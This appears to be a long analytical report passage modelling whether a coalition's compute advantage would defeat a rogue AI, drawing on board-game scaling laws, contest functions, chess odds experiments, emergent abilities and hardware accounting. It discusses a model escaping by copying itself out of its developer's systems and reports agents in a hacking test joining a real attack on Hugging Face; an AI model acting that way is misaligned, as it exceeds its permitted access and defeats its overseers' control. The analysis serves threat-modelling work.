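The power law breaks down when a player can no longer improve. In Hex, Connect Four and Pentago, ratings stopped rising once agents approached perfect play, and the estimates of β exclude the flat part. If the weaker side is 200 points short of perfect play, the stronger side's expected score cannot exceed 76%, even with unlimited compute, and if both sides play perfectly, the hundredfold advantage in compute does not change the odds.

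A bigger game raises this ceiling. In Jones's experiments, the compute needed for perfect play grew about sevenfold each time the board gained a row and a column. Real-world conflicts have far more possible moves than Hex, so few people would expect present systems to reach the ceiling. They might reach it in parts of a conflict, though. For example, a lock that nobody can pick or a proof that a program has no flaws of a certain kind would hold against an opponent with any amount of compute.

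Beating a fixed opponent also requires only a fixed level of skill. Fogelson and colleagues note that any budget smartphone can now defeat a world chess champion. A supercomputer is much stronger, but its win rate against a human player is hardly higher than the phone's, so win rate is a poor measure of how much stronger it is.

More compute can make a player worse. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained agents on Checkers and on Oware, a seed-capturing game. Ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point and then fell. The Oware agents had not reached perfect play, since another set trained with different settings reached higher ratings.

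They trace the failure to the way these games end. Both sides lose pieces as the game goes on, so many different games finish in the same few nearly empty positions, which an agent sees very often in training. The larger Oware networks learned to judge these endings better but became worse at openings. This hurt their play because the opening often decides the game, whereas a simple search can find the right move when few pieces remain. The largest network first learned the early positions and then forgot them as training continued. The evidence for Checkers is weaker because the common endings do not stand out as clearly in the data.

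Zheng and colleagues found a smaller reversal in Craftax, where a larger model beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴ and beat it again at 10¹⁵. They think agents at this stage were replacing one skill, fighting enemies, with a more rewarding one, finding the way into a dungeon. Replacing a skill takes no extra capacity, so the smaller model, which got more practice for the same compute, had the advantage.

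The formula also overestimated the ratings of the largest runs, by about 80 points for both agents at 10¹⁹ FLOP. On Craftax, the configurations that the scaling laws recommended gained only about 123 points between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, while the fitted slope predicts 224. If the true slope at high compute is about 123 points per tenfold increase, a tenfold compute advantage there gives an expected score of 67% instead of 78%.

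Another weakness of Elo ratings is that they assume transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C even more often. Rock, paper and scissors break this rule, so ratings for them would be useless. In a conflict, a system that loses to every other opponent might still have the one strategy that beats a stronger system. In the extreme case, one side lacks an ability entirely, and no difference in ratings describes that well.

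### One engagement or many

When a conflict consists of many engagements, the odds of winning it also depend on how many of them a side must win. At β = 0.55, a side with a hundredfold advantage wins a single engagement 93% of the time. Its chance of winning nine out of nine is only about 50%, because 0.926⁹ is 0.50. If it only has to win most of the nine, it fails about once in 5,000 attempts.

For a side that cannot afford a single loss, the number of engagements at which its odds become even is

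n = ln 2/ln(1 + R^(−β)) ≈ 0.69 × R^β

This is the same calculation as for a model that has to get every step of a long task right.

| For a side that must win every engagement | β = 0.55 | β = 1 | β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning one, with R = 100 | 93% | 99% | 99.7% |
| Chance of winning nine in a row, with R = 100 | 50% | 91% | 98% |
| Engagements at which its odds are even, with R = 100 | 9 | 70 | 276 |
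| Advantage it needs for a 99% chance of winning 100 in a row | 19 million | 10,000 | 1,200 |

The last row shows how strongly the required advantage depends on β. To be safe over a hundred engagements, a side needs about twelve times the advantage of the running example with the Hex exponent, but more than any realistic amount of hardware could provide with the Connect Four exponent.

The same arithmetic works against the weaker side if its own plan has many steps that must all succeed. An attacker that wins 7% of engagements and needs three wins in a row succeeds about once in 2,900 attempts. Repetition hurts whichever side has to win every engagement, whether that side is stronger or weaker.

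The calculation treats engagements as independent, but they seldom are. If the same hidden flaw decides all nine, they amount to a single engagement, and the stronger side's chance stays at 93%. A defender that survives an attack may also learn from it and do better next time, and an attacker that wins once may capture resources and change R.

### Ratio and difference forms

Economists call a formula that converts two sides' efforts into their chances of winning a contest success function. They use such formulas to study lobbying, lawsuits, elections and wars. In 1980 Gordon Tullock, who was interested in how much firms spend competing for government favours, used a ratio form:

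p = x^m/(x^m + y^m)

Here p is one side's chance of winning, x is its effort, y is the other side's effort, and m determines how decisive effort is. When m = 1 the contest is a lottery, and when m is very large the side with more effort almost always wins. If effort is compute and m is β, this is the same formula as the one in the Elo derivation.

Jack Hirshleifer compared it in 1989 with a difference form, in which the gap between the two efforts is what counts:

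p = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − y)))

The constant k sets how much each unit of the gap matters.

Under the ratio form, 100 units of effort against 1 gives the same odds as 100,000 against 1,000. A side that makes no effort is certain to lose to an opponent that makes any, so neither side can safely disarm. Hirshleifer considered this a serious flaw, because in reality people sometimes submit and rivals sometimes stay at peace. Under the difference form, a side that makes no effort still has some chance of winning, so submission or peace can be rational. He later suggested that the ratio form suits fighting on open ground with good information, and that the difference form suits conflicts in which the loser can find refuge and the winner gets tired or distracted.

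The two forms give different odds as both sides' compute grows. The table calibrates each form to give the coalition a 93% chance of winning when the rogue has 10²³ FLOP and the coalition has 10²⁵. It then changes both budgets but keeps the hundredfold ratio. The last column applies the difference form to the gap in loss instead of the gap in compute.

| Rogue's and coalition's compute (FLOP) | Ratio of compute | Difference in compute | Difference in loss |
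|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² and 10²⁴ | 93% | 56% | 97% |
| 10²³ and 10²⁵ | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ | 93% | Over 99.99% | 85% |

Each time both sides scale up, the coalition's chance of winning rises if the difference in compute decides contests, but falls, eventually to 50%, if the difference in loss does. The board-game experiments support the ratio form, at least below the level of perfect play. Neumann and Gros also found that a network's loss on positions labelled by a game solver poorly predicted how its playing strength would scale, which counts against the last column. But nobody has run a comparable experiment on a conflict in which one side can hide.

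Both forms treat the two sides alike. Jones made his games fair by letting each agent play each colour equally often, but attackers and defenders have different jobs. Fogelson and colleagues point out that progress in finding software flaws may help attackers while progress in writing patches and detecting intrusions helps defenders, so a single scale may not fit both. The usual fix is to multiply one side's strength by a weight. At β = 0.55, a hundredfold advantage in compute makes a side about 13 times as strong, so the advantage disappears if the opponent's task is about 13 times easier. At β = 1.3, the task would have to be about 400 times easier.

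Economists also use p to mean a share of the prize instead of a chance of winning it. For the weaker side, a 7% chance of taking everything is very different from a guaranteed 7% share. An AI that wanted only to survive might settle for the share, but the gamble is much more dangerous for everyone else.

### Material against skill in chess

Chess players have long made games between unequal players worth playing by giving odds, which means the stronger player starts without a piece. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess* (2023), the blogger titotal used odds to find out how much extra material makes up for a huge disadvantage in skill.

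Titotal had a rating of about 1100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, according to an online conversion. The opponent was Stockfish 14, a chess program with an estimated rating of 3549. The Elo formula gives a player with titotal's rating about one chance in 1.3 million of beating it. Titotal removed pieces from Stockfish's side and played enough games to get a rough win rate. Material is measured in standard point values, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9.

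| Removed from Stockfish | Titotal's advantage in material | Titotal's win rate | Rating needed to do as well without a handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 14% | 2% | About 2750 |
| Two bishops | 18% | About 50% | About 3549 |
| Queen | 30% | 90% | About 3900 |

The samples are small, with ten games at queen odds, four against an opponent without bishops, and about fifty at rook odds. At knight odds, titotal lost every game. The wins came from avoiding blunders and trading pieces at every opportunity. Each equal trade increases the material ratio, so a lead of 39 points to 30 becomes 27 to 18 once both sides have lost their bishops and knights.

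In the weighted formula, the missing queen multiplied titotal's odds by about 12 million. Getting the same effect from compute would take about 280,000 times as much at β = 1.3 and trillions of times as much at β = 0.55. Titotal concluded that no level of intelligence guarantees victory against a large enough advantage in resources, and that a less intelligent but controllable AI might defeat a smarter rogue. But titotal also noted that chess cannot show how large the real-world equivalent of a queen would have to be.

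Commenters on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It chooses the move that would be best against perfect replies, and its developers optimised it for games that start with equal material. When it is a queen down, every move loses against perfect play, so it does not favour the moves most likely to confuse a human. A strong player who gives odds keeps pieces on the board, complicates the position and sets traps. On this view, the experiment gives only a lower bound on how much missing material superior skill can overcome.

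Later events supported the objection. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, another chess program, trained versions specifically to play with missing pieces against fallible humans. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) offers handicaps as large as a queen and both rooks. In March 2025 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimated the rating a person needs on the chess site Lichess to break even with these versions in games of about five minutes a side. His estimates were about 2550 at queen odds, 3050 at rook odds and 3200 at knight odds. Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, was then at 3131. Titotal's Lichess rating for fast games was 1200, which is 1,350 points below the break-even rating at queen odds. The Elo formula gives a player that far behind an expected score of about 1 in 2,400, whereas titotal had won 90% of the games against Stockfish.

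These figures may overstate the program's strength. According to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, people who start winning at one handicap move on to a harder one, while those who keep losing often keep playing, and many copy the program's fast pace and make more mistakes. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports 178 wins, two draws and no losses for the program in games of about a minute a side, and weaker though still grandmaster-level results in longer games. The developers explain that extra time helps the weaker player much more than the one giving odds. A side with more resources and less skill should therefore prefer a slow contest.

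Stockfish and Leela are both far stronger than any human at ordinary chess, but their results at queen odds are very different. Training for the actual contest can matter more than general strength, so a rating earned in one contest is a poor guide to performance in a modified version of it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply β from board games to a conflict with different rules.

Kaufman also observed that a handicap is worth more to a better player. A knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is around international master level (about 2400), roughly 600 at lower levels, and perhaps 50 between average eight-year-olds, who lose pieces so often that one extra knight hardly matters. Resources and skill therefore multiply each other, so a side that uses its hardware badly gains less from having a lot of it.

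Chess leaves out much of what matters in a real conflict, and the commenters disagreed about which side the omissions favour. Chess players take turns, so an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent gains little, while in the real world it could also act a thousand times as often. A clever player who is short of pieces cannot hide, recruit allies or refuse to start the game, as a clever rogue with few resources presumably would. But one commenter argued that the real world is so unpredictable that intelligence helps only on average over a long period. Being much smarter than a meteorologist does not help anyone forecast the weather a year ahead. In the formula, such unpredictability lowers β, and at a β of 0.1 a side with a hundred times as much compute would win only 61% of the time.

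## Abilities that appear abruptly

A power law like the one for Hex assumes that every increase in compute makes a player somewhat stronger. But on some tasks, language models of increasing size seem to have all failed until a larger one succeeded. If the size needed for such a task lies between the rogue's and the coalition's, the coalition can do something that the rogue cannot do at all, and a ratio of strengths no longer describes the contest.

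### The first reports

Wei, Tay and colleagues collected the best-known examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They plotted scores against training compute and looked for tasks on which scores stayed near chance and then rose well above it. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that other researchers use the word for any ability that developers did not train for.

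GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train. Sums with four or five digits needed 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, over 13 times as much.

Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was at fault and proposed a different kind of model. Google then scaled up the same basic design in PaLM, which beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

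In the running example, the rogue's 10²³ FLOP and the coalition's 10²⁵ FLOP are both enough for three-digit sums, but only the coalition's compute is enough for Word in Context. Wei and colleagues warn that these thresholds are not fixed, since better data or training methods can give a smaller model the same ability.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Many of the examples come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on it appeared under two scoring rules.

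Exact string match gives a point only if the whole answer is correct, so a model that gets four digits out of five right scores the same as one that writes nonsense. Multiple-choice grade gives a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. On a question with two options, a model whose probability for the right one rises from 10% to 49% scores zero throughout, but gets full marks at 51%.

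"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested whether abrupt jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. On two arithmetic tasks, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong digits. Under the stricter rule, which gives credit only for fully correct answers, a much larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest models were slightly better than chance. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when multiple-choice grade was replaced with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The paper also produced new "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

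Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models got better with scale at predicting the correct answers even while their accuracy stayed flat. But they thought the lack of partial credit could at best partly explain the abrupt gains, because several of their examples were classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to grade.

### How a smooth law produces a sharp rise

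Suppose that an answer has T tokens and every one must be right. If the model's reducible loss is ℓ per token and there is only one correct answer, it gets each token right with probability e^(−ℓ). It gets them all right with probability

accuracy = e^(−ℓT)

Each hundredfold increase in compute divides ℓ by about 2.04. The table starts from a model with ℓ = 0.1.

| Compute relative to the first model | Loss per token (ℓ) | Accuracy, 10 tokens | Accuracy, 50 tokens |
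|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.049 | 61% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.024 | 79% | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 89% | 56% |

The same four models seem to improve in opposite ways on short and long tasks. On the ten-token task, the first model succeeds more than a third of the time, and each further hundredfold increase in compute adds less than the one before. On the 50-token task, the first model looks incapable, and would get every question wrong on a 100-question test about half the time. The next model is right 13 times as often, and the gains in percentage points keep growing. On a 200-token task, the success rate would still be only 0.8% after a ten-thousandfold increase in compute.

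Lengthening the answer moves the curve of accuracy against the logarithm of compute to the right without making it steeper. Reaching a given accuracy on a 50-token answer takes about 32,000 times the compute needed for the same accuracy on a ten-token answer. At its steepest, the curve rises by 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, close to the 12 and 17 points that Epoch AI measured on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5. Raising accuracy from 10% to 90% takes between eight and nine orders of magnitude more compute.

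The formula therefore explains ordinary benchmark curves well but real jumps less well. For a score to rise from 10% to 90% with ten times the compute, the loss on the task would have to fall with an exponent of about 1.3 instead of 0.155. The loss on a single skill could fall that fast, since 0.155 describes the average over all text, but the scoring rule would then only magnify a drop in loss that was already steep.

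The formula also treats errors on different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) extends the formula to models that choose only among their most likely tokens, where the loss alone does not determine accuracy. The paper counts a token as right if it is among the model's top few choices, and the probability of getting many tokens right in a row again follows an S-curve.

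### Jumps that come from long chains of steps

Whether a strict scoring rule is misleading depends on how useful a partly correct answer is. A translation with one wrong word is still useful. A break-in that needs 50 correct steps and fails on the 49th may gain the attacker nothing, so counting only complete successes is the right way to measure it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure that matters for policy may be all-or-nothing.

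This jump follows the same arithmetic as one caused by a strict scoring rule, but changing the metric will not remove it, because it comes from the task itself. A developer can still foresee it by recording how often each step succeeds, since that rate would rise steadily before whole chains start to work. Recording only completed break-ins would show no progress for a long time.

Retrying makes the jump less abrupt. In the table, a model that completes the 50-token task 9% of the time needs about eight attempts for an even chance of success, and one with a hundred times the compute needs about two. If a model can retry freely and can tell when it has failed, the coalition's advantage is that its model needs about a quarter as many attempts. If the first failure raises an alarm, the coalition's model is more than three times as likely to succeed.

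### Jumps that come from a change inside the network

Snell and colleagues found that performance on two benchmarks, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, still jumped when they measured the probability of the correct answer, a continuous quantity. Something other than the scoring rule must explain such jumps, and researchers have found several possible causes by looking inside networks.

Attention heads are the components of a language model that select which earlier tokens to use when predicting the next one. An induction head is an attention head that completes repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again, the head attends to the word that followed "Ada" the first time and makes "Lovelace" more likely. These heads form suddenly during training, and many researchers think they underlie a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

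*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) gives a formula for when induction heads form. The number of training tokens needed is about 574,000 × B^0.63 × S^0.38, where B is the number of text sequences in each training step and S is the length of each sequence. The formula's predictions correlated with observations at 0.986. Model size, which ranged from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference.

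For steps of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 800 million tokens, or roughly 0.14% of the text the rogue would use for a 10²³ FLOP run under the Chinchilla recipe. Both sides' models would therefore acquire induction heads almost at the start of training, so an abrupt change in what a network computes does not necessarily separate a small developer from a large one.

Model size does matter for other abilities. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved snapshots throughout training. The models ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each size that started from different random values. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence of digits, all the models with 160 million or more parameters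 succeeded, while some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average.

Within a single training run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring snapshots. At the same moment, certain attention heads stopped spreading their attention evenly and focused on the tokens that mattered. To test whether this caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads into the snapshot just before the jump. That recovered most of the ability, so the earlier network could already do nearly everything else the task required.

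The researchers reproduced the effect with an artificial task in which the model had to work out whether three particular bits out of 16 contained an odd or even number of ones. Any two of the three bits give no information about the answer, so a head that finds only two of them does no better than before. The loss therefore stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. When they steered the heads towards the right bits, the model learned smoothly and almost at once.

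Training runs that differ only in their random starting point can also end up on opposite sides of a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from hundreds of starting points to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. Increasing the size gradually raised the chance that a run belonged to the successful group, rather than gradually raising the accuracy of every run. The two groups remained distinct when measured by loss instead of accuracy. Single-layer networks never managed the longer sums, however wide they were.

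Zhao and colleagues saw the same thing in real language models when they reset the last layer of a small Qwen model 80 times and resumed training on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, some versions with 0.5 billion parameters scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The rest scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the versions with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or higher. Part of the well-known jump on MMLU may therefore come from learning the format rather than the subject matter.

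These results partly support both sides of the original dispute. A particular network either has the ability or lacks it, as Wei and colleagues thought, but the size at which the ability appears depends partly on luck. A rogue somewhat below the usual threshold could therefore get the ability from a lucky training run. However, the evidence comes from models thousands of times smaller than frontier models, and nobody knows how many of the abilities that matter in a conflict depend on a few attention heads.

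Delayed generalisation, or grokking, is another abrupt change, although it comes with longer training instead of a larger model. Power and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2022 that a small network can memorise a table of clock arithmetic, fail on every entry left out of the table, and then, after many times more training, answer those entries almost perfectly. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues analysed such a network and found that it had been gradually building a general method, based on trigonometry, before its test score jumped.

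### Predicting a jump from smaller models

If progress inside the network is often continuous, a developer might be able to predict an ability before it appears, but attempts so far have had limited success. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores rose suddenly, got worse, rose and then fell, or showed mostly noise. Some tasks changed category when another team ran them with different settings, so a failed prediction may be due to the test as much as the model.

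Snell and colleagues made the most direct attempt to forecast a jump. They used fine-tuning, which means extra training on examples of one task, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They took models too weak to beat guessing when they saw only a few examples in the prompt.
2. They fine-tuned copies of these models on different amounts of data. With more data, weaker models began to succeed.
3. They fitted a curve to how the threshold moved with the amount of data, then extended it back to a few examples.

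On four benchmarks where larger models had already shown a jump, the method placed the threshold within 0.1 of its true position on the loss scale, and often much closer. In some cases it worked for models with up to four times the compute of the models used in the fit.

Fourfold is far less than a hundredfold. An error of 0.1 in loss is also large. Under the Chinchilla formula, it corresponds to about 15 times the compute at the rogue's level, and the entire gap between the rogue and the coalition is 0.15. This conversion is rough because losses on different text are not directly comparable.

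Smaller models are also hard to use as a guide. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are so sensitive to their training settings that the scaling law for loss did not appear when they tried only four combinations of settings at each size. With 256 combinations, they got an accurate law from models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They still advise against relying on extrapolated numbers, because small errors compound, and they note that better metrics reduce irregular scaling on particular tasks but do not eliminate it.

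Another approach is to look for warning signs during training. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracked RankMe, an estimate of how many independent directions a network's internal representations use. In all 54 combinations of task, model size and random starting point, RankMe shifted before the network learned a hard task. Such a signal would help a developer monitor its own model only if it rarely shifts when no new ability follows. It gives no warning about a model that somebody else is training in secret.

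Prediction is harder for the rogue than for the coalition. The coalition can train a model with 1% of its compute and test it to learn roughly what the rogue can do, without extrapolating. The rogue would have to extrapolate a hundredfold upwards in compute to estimate what the coalition can do. The coalition's advantage depends on both sides using similar methods. If the rogue had used fine-tuning to gain an ability at less compute than usual, tests of an ordinary small model would miss it, so the coalition would need to fine-tune its test models as well.

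### Humans and chimpanzees

The most famous argument for abrupt gains compares humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has a broadly similar structure. Yet humans have landed on the moon, while chimpanzees' survival depends largely on what humans do with their forests. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about catastrophic risks from AI since the 2000s, takes this as evidence that a modest increase in cognitive hardware can bring a vast increase in power. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he also argued that our ancestors' brains would not have kept growing for so long if each addition had brought sharply diminishing benefits.

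Under the rough conversion from brain size to compute in Greenblatt's estimate, a human brain, at 3.5 times the size of a chimpanzee's, corresponds to about 12 times the compute. The Chinchilla formula would predict that this increase cuts reducible loss by only about a third. A hundredfold compute advantage is nearly two twelvefold increases, so if the analogy held, the coalition's AI would be further ahead of the rogue's than humans are of chimpanzees.

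Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered the argument in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He agreed that the comparison would be alarming if natural selection had favoured skill at technology throughout, because tripling brain size would then have radically expanded that skill. But he argued that for most of the history of both species, selection did not primarily reward making technology, doing science or passing on knowledge, which is partly why chimpanzees are bad at these things. AI developers try to make every model useful, including the small ones. He therefore expects a slightly less capable but still very useful system to exist before any extremely powerful one.

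The fine-tuning experiments give this some support. Models that seemed to lack an ability often showed it after training on a modest amount of relevant data, so their poor results partly reflected what they had been optimised for. But each fine-tuned model still had its own, lower threshold.

Yudkowsky's side can reply that evolution did not select humans for landing on the moon or proving theorems, and that those abilities were by-products of a more general one. If training can stumble on a similarly general method, optimising every model for usefulness would not guarantee smooth progress.

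The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, puts more weight on culture. Humans can pass on what they learn, so knowledge accumulates over generations. Homo sapiens has had brains of about the modern size for some 300,000 years but spent most of that time as hunter-gatherers, so large brains alone did not give the species power over the planet. This account also involves a threshold, but a different one, because a species keeps advancing only if each generation discovers at least slightly more than it forgets.

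If Hanson is right, the analogy supports a smaller advantage for the coalition than the conversion suggests. The rogue's model and the coalition's both learn from the accumulated text of human civilisation, so both are past the cultural threshold. The coalition would have a comparable advantage only if another threshold of similar importance lay between the two models. A single species crossing one such threshold is very little evidence about how often they occur.

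### Thresholds between two rivals

When one rival has passed a threshold and the other has not, a modest advantage in compute becomes a monopoly on the ability. Suppose that finding flaws in a certain type of software requires 10²⁴ FLOP, and only the coalition has passed that level. It can find and repair the flaws, or exploit them against the rogue's systems, and the rogue cannot. With the Connect Four exponent, the rogue would still win about 7% of engagements, but none that depended on this skill. If both sides' compute keeps growing at the same rate, the monopoly lasts until the rogue reaches the threshold, which takes at most as many years as the coalition is ahead.

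If a threshold is equally likely to lie in any of the ten orders of magnitude between 10²⁰ and 10³⁰ FLOP, it has a 20% chance of falling in the gap, which covers two of them.

| Where the threshold lies | Who has the ability | Chance with 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP | Chance with 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the rogue | Both | 30% | 50% |
| Between the two | Only the coalition | 20% | 20% |
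| Above the coalition | Neither | 50% | 30% |

The chance would be 40% if the range were five orders of magnitude wide and 10% if it were 20 wide. With several abilities, a monopoly in at least one becomes likely. If ten abilities have independent thresholds, the chance that at least one threshold lies in the gap is 89%, but the chance that the rogue already has at least one of the abilities is 97%.

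As both sides grow, the chance of a monopoly in any one ability stays the same, while the chance that both have the ability rises. When a growing coalition passes a threshold, it also has that ability alone for some time before the rogue reaches it, so the 20% applies to a single moment, not the whole race.

The calculation treats a threshold as a single point, but an ability appears over a range of compute. A rise that takes one order of magnitude has a 10% chance of fitting entirely inside the gap. A rise as slow as the one in the token-chain table, which takes more than eight orders of magnitude, cannot fit, so chaining tokens under the average scaling law never gives the coalition a complete monopoly.

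Real thresholds may cluster, too. Wei and colleagues give a scale for 22 emergent abilities or techniques, and 16 of them lie between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. But this clustering probably reflects the models available in 2022 and the researchers' interest in tasks that only the largest could do. One of the 16, following instructions after fine-tuning, seemed to need 10²³ FLOP, but another team soon achieved it with smaller models of a different design. A rogue with a hundredth of the compute might likewise use a different design to gain an ability that only the largest models had.

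Thresholds can also favour the weaker side, because the coalition's greater skill may not matter once the rogue has an ability that is harmful on its own. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect large developers to reach dangerous abilities first. They suggest that these developers use their lead to prepare defences, for example by finding software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. They warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour attackers so strongly that even a superior model could not provide a defence.

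Preventing a harm may also require a threshold level of compute. Suppose that the thresholds for causing a certain harm and for preventing it are independent, and that each is equally likely to lie anywhere in the ten orders of magnitude used above. If the rogue has 10²³ FLOP and the coalition has 10²⁵, there is a 15% chance that the rogue can cause the harm while the coalition cannot yet prevent it. After both sides grow a hundredfold, that chance is still 15%, but the chance that the rogue can cause the harm and the coalition can prevent it rises from 15% to 35%. In this calculation, growth helps the coalition mainly by making an effective defence more common, not by making the dangerous case rarer.

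## What a coalition's compute advantage amounts to against a rogue AI

The rogue in the running example trains its own model on 1% of the coalition's compute. But a rogue AI could also be one of the coalition's own models that has copied itself out of its developer's systems or been stolen. The hundredfold ratio would then have quite different implications.

### Embodied and available compute

A model's embodied compute is the compute used to train it. The results of that training are stored in the model's parameters, so anyone who copies the parameter file gets the full benefit of that compute. Available compute is the hardware a side can use from now on. A rogue AI that trains from scratch with 1% as much hardware as the coalition is behind on both, but an escaped copy of the coalition's best model is behind only on available compute. The copy starts at R = 1, and the coalition's hundredfold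 hardware advantage affects only what each side trains next and how many copies it runs.

The rogue copy could hardly improve itself just by adding training compute. If the coalition trained the original in three months, the copy would need 25 years to use the same amount of compute again. If algorithms became 3.2 times as efficient each year, it would need about three years. Fine-tuning for a single skill takes far less compute, so the copy could still overtake the original at a particular skill.

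A rogue that starts from a downloadable model falls between these cases. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the organisation's findings, also reports a four-month lag for open models, so such a rogue starts at an R between 2 and 3, however little hardware it has.

In the incidents of 2026, the rogue agents had no hardware of their own. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a hacking test had joined a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because this was OpenAI's own test, the agents ran on computing power that OpenAI controlled, though OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

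A hardware ratio is of little use when rogue agents are running on compute their developer gave them. Either the developer or the cloud company can cut them off as soon as it notices what they are doing. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies monitor for suspicious activity and develop ways to shut down harmful models quickly. Until somebody notices, the agents could have much more compute than an outside rogue could get.

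### Correcting the headline ratio

Suppose the rogue does train its own model and holds 1% of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a rough total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The rogue would have about 160,000, and everyone else together would have 99 times as many.

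Rival companies own the other 99% of the world's compute and use it for many purposes, so nobody trains a single model on all of it. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly 11 times the rogue AI's stock. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's total, so even if they pooled everything, they would have less than 50 times the rogue AI's stock.

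Developers spend a minority of their research compute on training the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that final training runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A rogue AI that already knows what works could skip much of this work.

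| Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|
| All other AI hardware against the rogue's | 99 |
| OpenAI's compute against the rogue's | 11 |
| Final training runs only, if the rogue spends 22.6% of its compute on them | 4.5 |
| Final training runs only, if the rogue spends all of its compute on them | 1 |

The last two rows are rough because they combine OpenAI's share for 2024 with its hardware at the end of 2025 and leave out the compute that OpenAI uses to serve customers. Including that compute would lower the ratio further. However, Denain and Wu measured spending, and chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the final runs' share of the actual computation is probably higher than 9.6%.

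Experiments also raise effective compute by producing better algorithms. Epoch AI doubts that ideas leaking from the leaders could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. A follower that instantly understood a new method would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months, and the leaders would move on in that time. Z.ai had good reason to copy the leaders, yet it devoted nearly as small a share to final runs as OpenAI did.

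The rogue would also find it hard to get 1% of the world's hardware. Renting 160,000 comparable chips at the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume would cost between $2 billion and $4 billion a year. Chips are smuggled on this scale. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. But China had data centres and power stations ready for them, which a rogue would not have. If the rogue had a tenth as much hardware, the ratios would be ten times higher than those in the table.

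All these corrections multiply or divide the headline ratio, so they fit into one formula:

effective ratio = R × (sc/sr) × (qc/qr) / (h × g^t)

Here sc and sr are the shares of their hardware that the coalition and the rogue AI put into their best models, and qc and qr measure the quality of their algorithms and data. The safety handicap has two parts, a loss of effective compute (h) and a delay in years (t). The yearly growth in effective compute is g.

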